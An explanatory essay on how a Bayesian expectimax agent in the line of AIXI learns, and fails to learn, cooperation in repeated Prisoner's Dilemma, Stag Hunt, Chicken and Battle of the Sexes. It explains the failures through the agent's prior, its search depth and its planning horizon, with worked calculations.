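# Why a Bayesian expectimax agent misses rare cooperative strategies in repeated games, and what search depth changes

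## The agent, its search tree and its opponents

A Bayesian expectimax agent is a program, or a mathematical idealisation of one, that acts in an environment it only partly knows. It assigns a probability to each of a set of possible descriptions of that environment, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over some future period. In a repeated game, the environment is another player, and the agent has to learn what kind of player it faces during rounds that already count towards its total reward.

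Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, had such an agent, called AIξ, play five simple games against a range of opponents. It quickly learned to cooperate with some of them, but not with one that cooperated only after the agent had cooperated three times in a row. The explanation depends on the game's payoffs, the agent's beliefs about its opponents, and how far ahead it searches.

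### The game and the opponents

In each round, two players choose between two moves at the same time. Each then learns what the other did and collects a reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the moves are called "cooperate" and "defect", after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately and can keep quiet or inform on each other. Poland and Hutter used the following rewards for the agent, and the same rewards with the roles reversed for the opponent.

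| | Opponent defects | Opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defects | 1 | 4 |
| Agent cooperates | 0 | 3 |

Cooperating earns the agent 1 point less than defecting in the current round, whatever the opponent does. The agent gets 0 instead of 1 if the opponent defects, and 3 instead of 4 if the opponent cooperates. The agent also gets 3 points more when the opponent cooperates than when it defects, whichever move the agent makes. Over many rounds, defecting can be much worse than cooperating, because the opponent may respond to the agent's past behavior, and mutual defection gives the agent 1 point per round while mutual cooperation gives it 3. An agent that maximizes only its own reward therefore has no reason to cooperate except the effect on later rounds.

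Tit-for-tat is the best-known opponent that responds this way. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects against it gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while an agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round.

Poland and Hutter added two stricter variants of tit for tat, called "two tit for tat" and "three tit for tat". An n-step tit-for-tat player, as this family is called here, starts by defecting and cooperates only when the agent's last n moves were all cooperative. (The similarly named "tit for two tats" is milder and forgives a single defection.) Against the three-step version, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 in each of the first three rounds and 3 in every later round, while an agent that always defects earns 1 per round. The cooperator therefore earns 3 points less than the defector over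 the first three rounds, then 2 points more in each later round. The initial loss is an example of the cost of exploration, which is the reward an agent gives up by trying a sequence of moves instead of playing the best one it knows. If the agent later defects once, it earns 4 in that round, but must then cooperate three more times for 0 points before the opponent cooperates again.

### Models, weights and the mixture

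The agent does not know which opponent it faces, but it has a model class, the set of all opponents it considers possible. For every possible history of play, each model specifies the probability that the opponent will cooperate next. Before the first round, the agent assigns each model a prior weight, the probability it gives to that model being the true one.

To predict the next move, the agent averages the predictions of all its models, each multiplied by its current weight. The result is the Bayes mixture, written ξ. When the opponent's move x arrives, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to x, and divides by the probability that the mixture gave to it:

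$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(x),\qquad w_\nu\;\leftarrow\;w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

Here ν runs over the models, and all the probabilities depend on the history of play. The new weight, called the posterior weight, is the starting weight for the next round.

If the class contains only tit-for-tat and a player who tosses a coin, each has a prior weight of 1/2. Tit-for-tat is certain to cooperate in the first round and the coin-tosser does so half the time, so the mixture gives cooperation a probability of 3/4. If the opponent cooperates, the weight of tit-for-tat rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. If the agent itself defected in that round, tit-for-tat must defect in the next. The weight of tit-for-tat then rises to 4/5 if the opponent defects and drops to zero if the opponent cooperates. Aslanides (2016) stresses in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with a software demonstration of agents of this type,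 that no later observation can raise a model's probability once it has reached zero, which is a good reason never to give a model a prior of zero.

The class in Poland and Hutter's simulations was much larger, though still simple. It contained every player whose chance of cooperating depends only on the two moves of the previous round. There are four possible pairs of previous moves, so four unknown probabilities describe such a player. If all values of these probabilities are equally likely at the start, the mixture reduces to a rule that Laplace found. The predicted chance that the opponent cooperates is (c + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of times the pair of moves just played has occurred before and c is the number of times the opponent cooperated after it. The prediction is 1/2 for a pair that has never occurred, falls to 1/3 if the opponent defects after its first occurrence, and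 falls to 1/4 if the opponent defects again after the second. Two-step and three-step tit-for-tat lie outside the class because they depend on more than one previous round, although the class contains players that imitate them by chance.

The mixture predicts well even if it gives the true opponent a low prior weight. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) adapt earlier work by Hutter to prove a bound on the mixture's total expected squared prediction error over the whole game. If the true opponent is in a countable model class, this total never exceeds the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the true model's prior weight. For a prior weight of one in a thousand, the bound is about 6.9, however long the game lasts.

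The guarantee holds for any sequence of moves the agent might make, but it covers only the predictions along the sequence it does make. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that to act well, the agent also needs accurate predictions for the moves it did not choose. An agent that has always defected may know precisely how its opponent responds to defection but have only its prior for predicting responses to other moves.

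### The expectimax formula and its tree

Choosing a move is a separate step from predicting one. Write y for the agent's moves, x for the opponent's, r for the agent's reward in a round, and h for the history so far. An agent that looks d rounds ahead from round t plays

$$y_t^{*}=\arg\max_{y_t}\sum_{x_t}\,\max_{y_{t+1}}\sum_{x_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{y_{t+d-1}}\sum_{x_{t+d-1}}\bigl(r_t+\dots+r_{t+d-1}\bigr)\;\xi\bigl(x_{t:t+d-1}\mid h,\,y_{t:t+d-1}\bigr)$$

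The last factor is the probability that the mixture assigns to the sequence of opponent's moves from round t to round t+d−1, if the agent makes the corresponding moves. The bracket is the total reward along that sequence. The name "expectimax" comes from the alternation of expectations (the sums) and maxima. Poland and Hutter state the formula with losses and minima, which is equivalent because a loss is a reward with its sign reversed.

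The number d is the depth of the search, and depth 1 means that the agent considers the current round only. (Poland and Hutter's printed formula runs one round further, to t+d, but their program and their remark that an agent of depth 1 is greedy both fit a count of d rounds.)

We can picture the agent's calculation as a tree whose root is the present moment. Two lines lead out of the root, one for each move the agent could make, and each splits in two for the opponent's possible moves. The first round therefore ends at four points: both players cooperate, both defect, only the agent defects, or only the opponent defects. At depth 2, the same pattern repeats from each of these points, so the second round ends in sixteen leaves, each carrying the total reward of its two rounds. A path from the root to a leaf is a branch, and everything below a given point is a subtree. Although the tree places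 the agent's move first, the players move simultaneously, so the opponent's move cannot depend on the agent's move in the same round. The agent can influence the opponent only from the next round on.

The agent works backwards from the leaves. Where the opponent moves, the agent averages the values below, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. Where the agent moves, it keeps the larger value. Hutter explains that averaging and maximising must alternate in chronological order because each of the agent's later moves can depend only on what it has seen by then.

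If the agent is certain that it faces tit-for-tat, and both players cooperated in the last round, searching two rounds ahead instead of one is enough to make it cooperate. The opponent will cooperate in this round, and in the next it will copy the move the agent makes now. At depth 1, the agent compares only the 4 it gets for defecting with the 3 it gets for cooperating, so it defects. At depth 2, cooperating twice pays 3 + 3 = 6, cooperating and then defecting pays 3 + 4 = 7, defecting twice pays 4 + 1 = 5, and defecting and then cooperating pays 4 + 0 = 4. The best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the second round, so the agent cooperates.

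### How the search produces exploration

In principle, a Bayesian expectimax agent doesn't need the special rule that makes many learning programs try unfamiliar actions, such as acting at random a few per cent of the time. Along every branch of the search tree, the agent updates the mixture's probabilities as if it had seen the moves on that branch. When it learns something useful on a branch, its later moves there are better informed, and their higher reward is included in the calculation at the root.

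Suppose the last round was mutual defection and the agent, which searches four rounds ahead, has two models of its opponent left: tit-for-tat with weight 1/4, and an opponent that always defects with weight 3/4. Defecting four times earns 4 points for certain. If the agent must fix all four moves in advance, each cooperative move loses 1 point and has a 1/4 chance of gaining 3 points in the next round, which is worth 0.75 points on average. Any fixed plan that includes cooperation therefore earns at most 3.75 points on average, so an agent restricted to fixed plans would keep defecting.

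The tree also contains plans that depend on what the opponent does. Suppose the agent cooperates now, which earns 0, and defects in the second round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in that round and the other opponent does not, so the agent learns which one it faces. The round is worth 4 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, or 1.75 on average. If the opponent is tit-for-tat, the agent cooperates in the third round for 0 and defects in the fourth for 4. Otherwise, it defects in both rounds for a total of 2. These last two rounds are worth 2.5 on average, which brings the whole plan to 4.25. The agent should therefore try cooperation, but only because it can stop if the opponent turns out not to be tit-for-tat.

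The 4 points at the end of the successful branch are virtual reward. The agent has not received them and probably never will. In its search tree, the agent multiplies them by the probability of reaching them, so here they add 1 point to the value of cooperating now. The agent starts an experiment only when the virtual reward, weighted in this way, is greater than the reward it expects to give up by experimenting. Reward that would arrive after the last level of the tree is not counted.

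Poland and Hutter contrast this with methods such as temporal-difference learning, a common way of estimating the value of actions from experience, which they say ignore how beliefs change along the tree. The resulting policies are greedy, and their designers have to restore exploration with ad hoc devices. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), a paper on planning with richer models, likewise argues that a Bayesian agent avoids short-sightedness by planning over its own possible future beliefs. Veness and colleagues add that this holds only if the true environment is in the model class and limits on computation do not matter.

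The second condition did matter in the 2005 simulations. The agent did not know the table of rewards at the start and had to discover it by playing. It would have been slow to do so on its own, because once it had found a tolerable reward, only a very deep tree would have given it a reason to look for a better one. Poland and Hutter therefore added a fictitious loss of −16, equivalent to a reward of 16 points, to the list of values that an untested combination of moves might turn out to have. No real game in the study offered a reward close to that, so even in these small games the agent explored partly because of what its designers had added. The fictitious value encouraged exploration only until the agent had seen the whole table, and it did not help with the harder question of how the opponent would respond to a long run of cooperation.

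### Depth and where the search ends

A full search takes a lot of computation because each round multiplies the number of branches by four (two own moves times two replies). A tree of depth d therefore has 4^d leaves, which is 16 at depth 2, 65,536 at depth 8 and 262,144 at depth 9. Most of the Bayesian agent's games lasted 100 rounds, and a tree covering all 100 would have had about 10^60 leaves. Poland and Hutter used a depth of 8 for most of their work.

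Later planners avoid searching the full tree by sampling. Veness and colleagues simulate possible futures one at a time and grow the tree mainly where the predicted reward is high. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a related method, in which the planner draws one model from the current posterior for each simulated future and uses it throughout that simulation. Sampling makes longer look-ahead practical, but it gives estimates where the full search gives exact values.

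An agent with limited search depth must also decide where its search ends. If it knows which round is the last and has enough computing power, it can always search to that round, so the depth shrinks by one with every move. The simplest alternative is a moving horizon, in which the agent searches to the same depth at every move, so the end point moves forward one round each time. But a plan that looked best in one round can then look worse in the next, because the agent judges it against a different end point.

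*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a case in which this stops the agent from ever collecting a reward. At each step the agent can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows with waiting, from 1/2 at once to 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on towards 1. An agent that looks two steps ahead prefers to wait and collect 2/3 at the next step. But by then its horizon has also moved, so it prefers to wait again for 3/4, and it keeps waiting forever. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes the fault to the agent wrongly anticipating its own later actions. Giving the horizon a fixed end point removes the problem.

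The harm done by a moving horizon depends on the game. Against a known tit-for-tat player, the depth-2 agent above always plans to cooperate now and defect in the next round. Because it replans each round, it never carries out the defection and cooperates indefinitely. Lattimore and Hutter also note that programs for games such as chess search to a fixed depth and seldom suffer seriously from it, presumably because few such games reward endless delay. A moving horizon does more harm against a player who demands several cooperative moves in a row, since an agent that abandons its plan halfway has given up reward on the experiment and gains nothing from it.

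For this reason Poland and Hutter also used what they call an almost consistent horizon. The agent searches to depth 8 at its first move, to depth 7 at the second, and so on down to depth 2, then starts again at 8. All seven searches in a cycle end at the same round, so a plan that the agent begins early in the cycle mostly keeps the same end point. The horizon is only almost consistent because the next cycle begins in the last round of the old plan, and a sequence that crosses from one cycle into the next can still break off. The countdown stops at 2 because at depth 1 the agent is greedy, as in the small tree above, and one greedy defection could end a run of cooperation that had taken several rounds to establish.

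Under both schemes, the search still ends at some point. *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, a paper on how agents should value distant rewards, states that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one.

### AIXI

The agent in these simulations is a small-scale version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI uses the same formula with a different model class, which contains every environment that a computer program could generate. The prior weight of an environment halves with each additional bit in the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments start with more weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can compute the weights, but it serves as a reference point for theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and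 colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats "Universal AI" of this kind as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

Poland and Hutter chose their class of one-round players because they could compute with it and had not tailored it to the games. They expected the results to be a good indication of how a universal learner would behave. That is plausible for the search, which has the same form in both agents. It is less certain for the beliefs, because AIXI's model class contains three-step tit-for-tat itself, while the simulated agent's class contains only chance imitations of it.

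## Prisoner's Dilemma: one, two or three cooperative moves before the opponent responds

Poland and Hutter had their agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma against four fixed opponents: a player who chooses each move with equal probability, tit-for-tat, and the two-step and three-step versions of tit-for-tat. Each game lasted 100 rounds. The agent predicted its opponent with the class of one-round players described above, and had to learn both the table of rewards and the opponent's behavior from the same moves. It searched with the almost consistent horizon, so it made a full depth-8 search in rounds 1, 8, 15 and so on, fifteen times per game.

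The table below shows how much the agent could gain or lose. The totals follow from the rewards and the opponents' rules, and those for the random player are averages.

| Opponent | Always defect, 100 rounds | Always cooperate, 100 rounds | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 250 | 150 | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 103 | 300 | cooperate |
| Two-step tit-for-tat | 100 | 294 | cooperate |
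| Three-step tit-for-tat | 100 | 291 | did not learn to cooperate |

The agent soon defected in every round against the random player, which is correct because its moves don't affect that player's later ones. It also soon settled on cooperation with tit-for-tat and with the two-step version. It did not find steady cooperation with the three-step version, although the reward is almost the same (291 points, compared with 294 for the two-step version).

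Poland and Hutter plot the share of cooperative moves up to each round, which lags behind changes in the agent's behavior. If the agent defects five times early on and cooperates ever after, the share is 95 per cent at round 100, and the gap to full cooperation shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds played. A slowly climbing curve can therefore come from an agent that switched to cooperating within a few rounds.

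The results for the random player come from ten repetitions. The agent and the three tit-for-tat players are deterministic, so repeating their games would give the same results, and each of those results describes a single sequence of 100 rounds. In his course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter describes the experiment as a "brute-force approximation" of AIXI and sums it up as "AIXI behaves appropriately", which is fair for three of the four fixed opponents.

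### Where the prediction rule comes from

The agent predicts the opponent's next move with Laplace's rule, and the rule's derivation shows why a few early disappointments count for so much. Take one of the four possible pairs of previous moves, for example "the opponent defected and the agent cooperated". Let θ be the unknown probability that the opponent cooperates after this pair. If the pair has occurred several times, and the opponent cooperated c times and defected f times afterwards, a player with a given θ produces that particular sequence of replies with probability θ^c(1−θ)^f. The agent considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start, so the mixture's probability for the sequence is the average over θ:

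$$\xi(c,f)=\int_0^1\theta^{c}(1-\theta)^{f}\,d\theta=\frac{c!\,f!}{(c+f+1)!}$$

The predicted chance of cooperation next time is the probability of the sequence with one more cooperative reply, divided by the probability of the sequence so far:

$$\frac{\xi(c+1,f)}{\xi(c,f)}=\frac{(c+1)!\,f!}{(c+f+2)!}\cdot\frac{(c+f+1)!}{c!\,f!}=\frac{c+1}{c+f+2}$$

Hutter (2007) gives this derivation in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* and describes how Laplace used it. Laplace believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since the creation, so he put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. The agent keeps separate counts for each of the four pairs of moves, so even dozens of observations of the opponent's reply to mutual defection would not change its estimate for a pair it has seen once.

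For the tit-for-tat family, the relevant pair is the one in the example. Suppose the opponent has been defecting and the agent, which has never cooperated with it, begins a run of cooperative moves. The opponent defects again in the first round. From the second round on, the agent's estimate and the opponents' actual moves are as follows.

| Round of the run | Agent's estimate that the opponent will cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Two-step | Three-step |
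|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 3 | 1/3 | – | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | 1/4 | – | – | cooperates |

With the three-step opponent, each unanswered cooperative move lowers the agent's estimate that the opponent will cooperate, even though it brings the opponent closer to cooperating. The estimate reaches 1/4 in the round in which the opponent is certain to cooperate. The agent also has to choose its move in that round before it sees the opponent's. If it defects, it collects 4 points once and the opponent goes back to defecting, so only a fourth cooperative move in a row secures lasting cooperation.

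If the agent gives up early, the refusals stay in its counts. When it cooperates twice, is refused both times and then defects, its estimate of the chance of a cooperative reply falls from 1/2 at the start of the first run to 1/4 at the start of the second. If the second run also ends after two refusals, the third begins with 1/6. After f refusals and no success, the agent estimates the chance of at least one success in three further attempts as 3/(f+4). This chance falls from 3/4 to 1/2 after one abandoned run of two moves, and to 3/8 after two such runs.

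Each completed run with the two-step opponent adds one refusal and then one cooperative reply, which brings the estimate back to 1/2, calculated as (1+1)/(2+2) after the first run. Each completed run with the three-step opponent adds two refusals and one cooperative reply, so the estimate is 2/5 after the first run and approaches 1/3 after further runs.

### Opponents outside the model class

Two-step and three-step tit-for-tat are outside the agent's model class, but the mismatch affects only one of the four pairs of moves. Both opponents defect after any defection by the agent, and once they have cooperated, they keep cooperating as long as the agent does. One-round players can follow these rules exactly. The opponent's reply depends on earlier rounds only when the opponent defected and the agent cooperated in the previous round.

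Poland and Hutter suggest representing the two-step and three-step opponents by players in the class that answer a cooperative move with a fixed probability p, chosen so that the agent has to cooperate two or three times on average before they respond. They give p = 1/2 for the two-step opponent and p ≈ 0.57 for the three-step one.

The second figure does not fit their description. If each cooperative move has an independent chance p of success, let m be the average number of moves needed. The agent always makes the first move, and with probability 1−p it is then back where it started:

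$$m=1+(1-p)\,m\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=\frac{1}{p}$$

Poland and Hutter correctly give p = 1/2 for an average wait of two moves, but an average of three requires p = 1/3, not their 0.57. With p = 0.57 the average wait would be about 1.75 moves, so the stand-in for the stricter opponent would respond sooner than the one for the milder opponent. The value 1/3 also matches the long-run share of cooperative replies that the agent receives if it keeps completing runs. Poland and Hutter do not show how they arrived at 0.57, and the web version of their report has the same number. The error does not affect the simulations, because the agent's prior covers every value of p and the program never uses a particular one.

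Even with the right value, the imitation is only approximate. The probability that a player with p = 1/3 refuses exactly twice and then cooperates is (2/3)² × 1/3, or about 15 per cent. More importantly, the player has no memory of the agent's progress. An agent that believes it faces such a player has no reason to think that two unanswered moves have brought it closer to success, and so no special reason to make the third.

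The model class alone doesn't fully explain the result, because the two-step opponent is also outside the class and the agent learned to cooperate with it. The three-step opponent differs more from the closest model in the class than the two-step opponent does, but the agent could still learn to cooperate despite some mismatch.

The uniform prior makes the agent doubt that the opponent will ever respond to cooperation, and also that the response would last. Hutter points out that a uniform density over θ gives zero probability to θ = 1 exactly, so no amount of evidence can convince the agent that an opponent always responds in the same way. He calculates that after m identical outcomes in a row, the chance that the next k will also be the same is (m+1)/(m+k+1). Before the agent has experienced any mutual cooperation, m is zero, and the chance that the opponent keeps cooperating for four more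 rounds is only 1/5.

Hutter's remedy is to give some prior probability to exact values such as 0 and 1. In this game, that would make the agent value cooperation more highly but give up sooner on an opponent that is slow to cooperate. Suppose the prior is one third uniform, one third on "always cooperates after this pair" and one third on "never does". Before the agent has seen any cooperation, the chance that it lasts four more rounds doubles from 1/5 to 2/5. But a single refusal rules out "always" and makes "never" more likely, so the estimated chance of cooperation falls from 1/2 to 1/9 after one refusal and 1/16 after two, compared with 1/3 and 1/4 under the uniform prior.

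### Why the search did not find the longer run worthwhile

Poland and Hutter attribute the failure to a general weakness of the search. It arises when a sequence of n moves, here three cooperative moves in a row, would pay off against the true opponent while the agent gives that kind of opponent little weight. To discover that the sequence is worth trying, the agent must follow a branch of its search tree through all n moves and the opponent's replies. The mixture gives this branch a very small probability, which they put at the order of exp(−n).

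The agent weights the virtual reward beyond the branch by this probability, but it loses a point with every cooperative move whether or not the opponent responds. The experiment therefore looks worthwhile only if the reward beyond the branch is larger than the loss by a factor of order exp(n).

Each round yields at most 4 points, so the agent needs many rounds to collect that much virtual reward. The necessary depth therefore grows exponentially with n, and the computation grows even faster because each additional round multiplies the number of leaves by four. Poland and Hutter mention both "exponential depth" and an "exponentially large subtree"; exponential depth is the more demanding requirement.

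A search depth of 8 would be ample if the agent knew that it faced the three-step opponent. It could cooperate for seven rounds and defect in the eighth, for a total of 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 16 points, while eight defections earn 8. But an agent with fresh counts gives the opponent's first two refusals and its later cooperation a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. It gives four more rounds of cooperation after that a probability of 1/5, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1/60. The 16-point branch therefore adds only about a quarter of a point to the value that the agent calculates at the root.

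Other branches of the search also add to the expected value of cooperating. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the opponent responding to the first cooperative move and 1/6 to it responding to the second, which can be enough for the agent to begin a run of cooperation. The three-step opponent responds to neither move. After a few such failures, the agent also considers these early responses less likely, so the search finds less virtual reward to offset the reward lost by cooperating.

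In this agent's model class, a long run of refusals before cooperation is much more likely at the outset than Poland and Hutter's exponential estimate implies. For a single stand-in with a fixed p, the probability of n−1 refusals followed by cooperation is (1−p)^(n−1) p, which does fall exponentially with n. But the agent averages over all values of p, and each refusal shifts weight toward lower values. By Hutter's formula for the mixture, the same sequence has probability 1/(n(n+1)) when the counts are fresh. For n = 3 this is 1/12, not far from exp(−3), which is about 1/20. For n = 10 it is 1/110, while exp(−10) is about 1/22,000.

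The paper's explanation still works for three steps, where the two formulas nearly agree. It also describes what can happen in larger model classes, where a rule that demands a long, specific sequence of moves may start with very little weight. The experiment does not test the exponential form, because it has only three run lengths and a single boundary, between two and three, which would fit any account in which longer runs are harder to discover. A second game, Stag Hunt, provides better evidence that search depth matters, because one more level was enough to change the result against the two-step opponent. A slower learner that explores by rule did learn to cooperate with the three-step player, so the long run was possible to learn.

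### The fictitious reward for untested moves

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows the reward table. At the start of the game it did not, and the fictitious loss of −16 influenced its choices. Poland and Hutter's program uses losses, from 0 for the best outcome to 4 for the worst. For each untested pair of moves, the agent averages over the possible losses consistent with what it has seen.

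If the agent treats all values on the list as equally likely, the average loss for an untested pair is 2 without the fictitious value of −16 and −1 with it. Without that value, an agent that had already found a loss of 1 would expect an untested pair to be worse. With it, an untested pair looks better on average than any real outcome. The agent also assigns a one-in-six chance to a loss of −16 that it could try to obtain repeatedly, so even a shallow search favors testing the pair.

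The fictitious reward makes the agent try every cell of the reward table that it can reach. Against the random player, it can reach all four within a few rounds. Against the stricter versions of tit-for-tat, it cannot reach two of the cells until the opponent cooperates, which requires a completed run of cooperative moves. The fictitious reward should therefore have encouraged cooperation for as long as those cells remained untested, and it may partly explain the result with the two-step opponent.

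The fictitious reward was not enough with the three-step opponent. The published curve shows how often the agent cooperated, but not whether it ever made three cooperative moves in a row. Even if it did, it would still have to defect to learn what defection earns against a cooperating opponent, and defecting makes the opponent require three cooperative moves again. By then the agent has seen the whole payoff table, and the fictitious reward no longer enters its calculations. It estimates a probability of about 2/5 that the opponent will answer a cooperative move with cooperation, and only the real rewards of 0 to 4 points can make further exploration worthwhile.

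## Stag Hunt and Chicken: one more level of depth and a shifting horizon

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together. A hunter who doesn't trust the other can chase rabbits alone, and the one who waits for the stag then gets nothing. If both chase rabbits, they compete and each catches fewer. Poland and Hutter used these rewards for the agent, where cooperating means hunting the stag:

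| | Opponent defects | Opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defects | 2 | 3 |
| Agent cooperates | 0 | 4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns more in the current round, but in the Stag Hunt the better choice for that round depends on what the opponent does. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 2 + p, so cooperating is better whenever p is above 2/3. Under Laplace's rule, the agent's estimate of p reaches 3/4 once the opponent has twice answered mutual cooperation with more cooperation. From then on, even a greedy agent would keep cooperating, so the agent needs to look ahead only to get cooperation started.

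### Depth 8 and depth 9

At depth 8, the agent did not learn to cooperate with two-step tit-for-tat, although it had done so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always defects against this opponent earns 200 points and one that always cooperates earns 392. When Poland and Hutter increased the depth to 9, the agent learned to cooperate. It did not learn to cooperate with the three-step opponent at either depth.

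They explain that defecting already scores fairly well in the Stag Hunt, so the agent has less reason to explore. In both games, mutual cooperation earns 2 more points per round than mutual defection (3 instead of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 4 instead of 2 in the Stag Hunt). But each unanswered cooperative move gives up 2 points in the Stag Hunt, compared with 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent knew that it faced the two-step player, its best plan for eight rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma would earn 19 points, 11 more than constant defection. In the Stag Hunt, it would earn 24 points, only 8 more. A ninth round would raise that gain to 10.

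The agent weights this gain by the small probability of the branch, but two more points were apparently enough to change the decision. The extra level of depth required four times as much computation, because the number of leaves rose from 65,536 to 262,144.

The game, the prior and the opponent were the same at both depths, which makes this the study's clearest evidence that search depth matters. (The countdown of the almost consistent horizon presumably also became one round longer.)

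More depth helps only if the agent's model predicts that the opponent will react. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) varied the search depth of a different kind of agent, which gave its partner's reward 30 per cent of the weight in its decisions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, searching two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's share of cooperative moves from 0.470 to 0.947 and its average reward from 2.37 to 2.93. Depth made no large difference with any of the other fixed partners. In the agent's model, its own last move changed the chance of a cooperative reply by about 0.99 with tit-for-tat and by no more than 0.08 with the others.

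For Poland and Hutter's agent facing the two-step player, the corresponding difference is about 1/3 after one refusal.

### How a moving horizon breaks off a run

At depth 9, the agent learned to cooperate with the two-step player only with the almost consistent horizon. It did not learn to do so with a moving horizon of the same depth, which took about six times the computation. The moving horizon requires a tree of 262,144 leaves in every round, while the almost consistent horizon, which counts down from 9 to 2, averages about 43,700 leaves per round.

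Poland and Hutter blame the shifting end point, which can make the agent drop a run it has begun. They saw the same problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the almost consistent horizon always did better.

It is not obvious why a later end point should do harm, since it adds a round in which cooperation could pay off. The agent abandons a run only if the extra round favors some other plan even more. This can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a search depth of 3. Suppose both players have just defected, and the agent believes three things about its opponent:

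- It defects after any defection by the agent.
- If it defected while the agent cooperated, it cooperates in the next round.
- After mutual cooperation, it tosses a coin.

The opponent will defect in round 1. The agent's best plan is to cooperate in rounds 1 and 2 and defect in round 3, which earns 0 + 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 points on average. Every other plan earns 5 points or less, so the agent cooperates and expects to do so again in round 2.

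In round 2, the horizon moves to round 4, so the tree now includes a new plan. The agent can defect now for 4 points, cooperate in round 3 for 0, and defect in round 4 for another 4, for a total of 8. If it cooperates now as planned, it can expect at most 3 + 4.75 = 7.75, so it defects and the run ends after one move.

If the opponent is really a two-step tit-for-tat player, cooperating in rounds 1 and 2 would have secured its cooperation in round 3. By changing its plan, the agent has instead earned 0 and 1, and has to start again. Poland and Hutter do not report which plan displaced the run in their own simulations, so the example shows only one way this can happen.

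With a fixed end point, the agent looks ahead only to round 3 when it decides in round 2. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 points and defecting is worth 4 + 1 = 5, so it cooperates as planned.

The countdown stops at depth 2 because a depth-1 search would lead the agent to defect. Suppose the opponent behaves as the agent believes, and both cooperated in round 2. In round 3, a depth-1 search would value defecting at 2.5 points and cooperating at 1.5. A new depth-3 search values cooperating at 6.625 points and defecting at 6.5, so the agent keeps cooperating.

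Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if the weights it gives to future rounds stay in the same proportion to each other as time passes. A moving horizon violates this condition at every move, because the first round beyond the old end point goes from no weight to full weight. The countdown from 8 to 2 violates it only when a new cycle starts and adds seven rounds at once.

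Another remedy is to estimate what happens after the end of the tree. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* mentions that chess programs that cut off their search add a heuristic reward at the last step. Poland and Hutter's agent had no such estimate, so it assigned no extra value to ending the search with an opponent ready to cooperate.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a text on robot control, points out that replanning at every step lets the controller take new measurements into account, although discarding the rest of each plan may look wasteful. The countdown keeps this advantage because the agent still searches again in every round.

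Robot planners can have the same fault, which Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) call "horizon-reset procrastination" in *LePlanner*. They studied planners that use a learned model to simulate the results of their actions and that plan five blocks of five actions at a time. If a planner is judged only by how close it is to the goal at the end of its plan, and it replans after every block, its deadline keeps moving, so it can approach the goal without reaching it.

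In one task, the planner had to push a T-shaped object into position. A standard search planner succeeded in 34 per cent of trials when it replanned after every block, and in 90 per cent when it carried out all five blocks before replanning. With 50 trials in each condition, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The planner did not have to infer an opponent's type, so low prior weights like those that hold back the Bayesian agent cannot explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues diagnosed the cause in a trained controller, which timed its arrival for the fifth block even when the goal was one block away, but they did not examine the search planner's plans in this way.

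### Stubborn opponents in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes

The agent can also miss a strategy of defecting. Poland and Hutter describe Chicken as a game between two coauthors who would each prefer the other to write the paper. If both defect, there is no paper and both get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the one who does the work gets 1. If both cooperate, each gets 2. Over many rounds, the two do best together by taking turns, which earns each an average of 2.5 points per round. One player can do even better by always defecting while the other does the work.

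The agent quickly adapted to an opponent who alternated between the two moves. This required no exploration, because the opponent's moves did not depend on the agent's. Poland and Hutter also tested a "stubborn" opponent, who cooperates only after the agent has defected three times in a row. The agent learned to cooperate with this opponent, so it earned 1 point per round while the opponent earned 4. If the opponent starts by defecting, an agent that always defects earns 388 points over 100 rounds, compared with 100 for one that always cooperates. The agent did learn to dominate a less stubborn opponent, who cooperated after two defections.

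In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. If they don't meet, both get nothing. If they do, the one who prefers that place gets 4 and the other gets 2. The agent learned to deal with a partner who alternated, but gave in to a stubborn partner who would go to the agent's favorite place only after the agent had insisted three times. Insisting earns 2 points less per round than giving in until the partner yields, and 2 points more per round afterwards, the same differences as in the Stag Hunt. Poland and Hutter report no game against a partner who yields after two moves.

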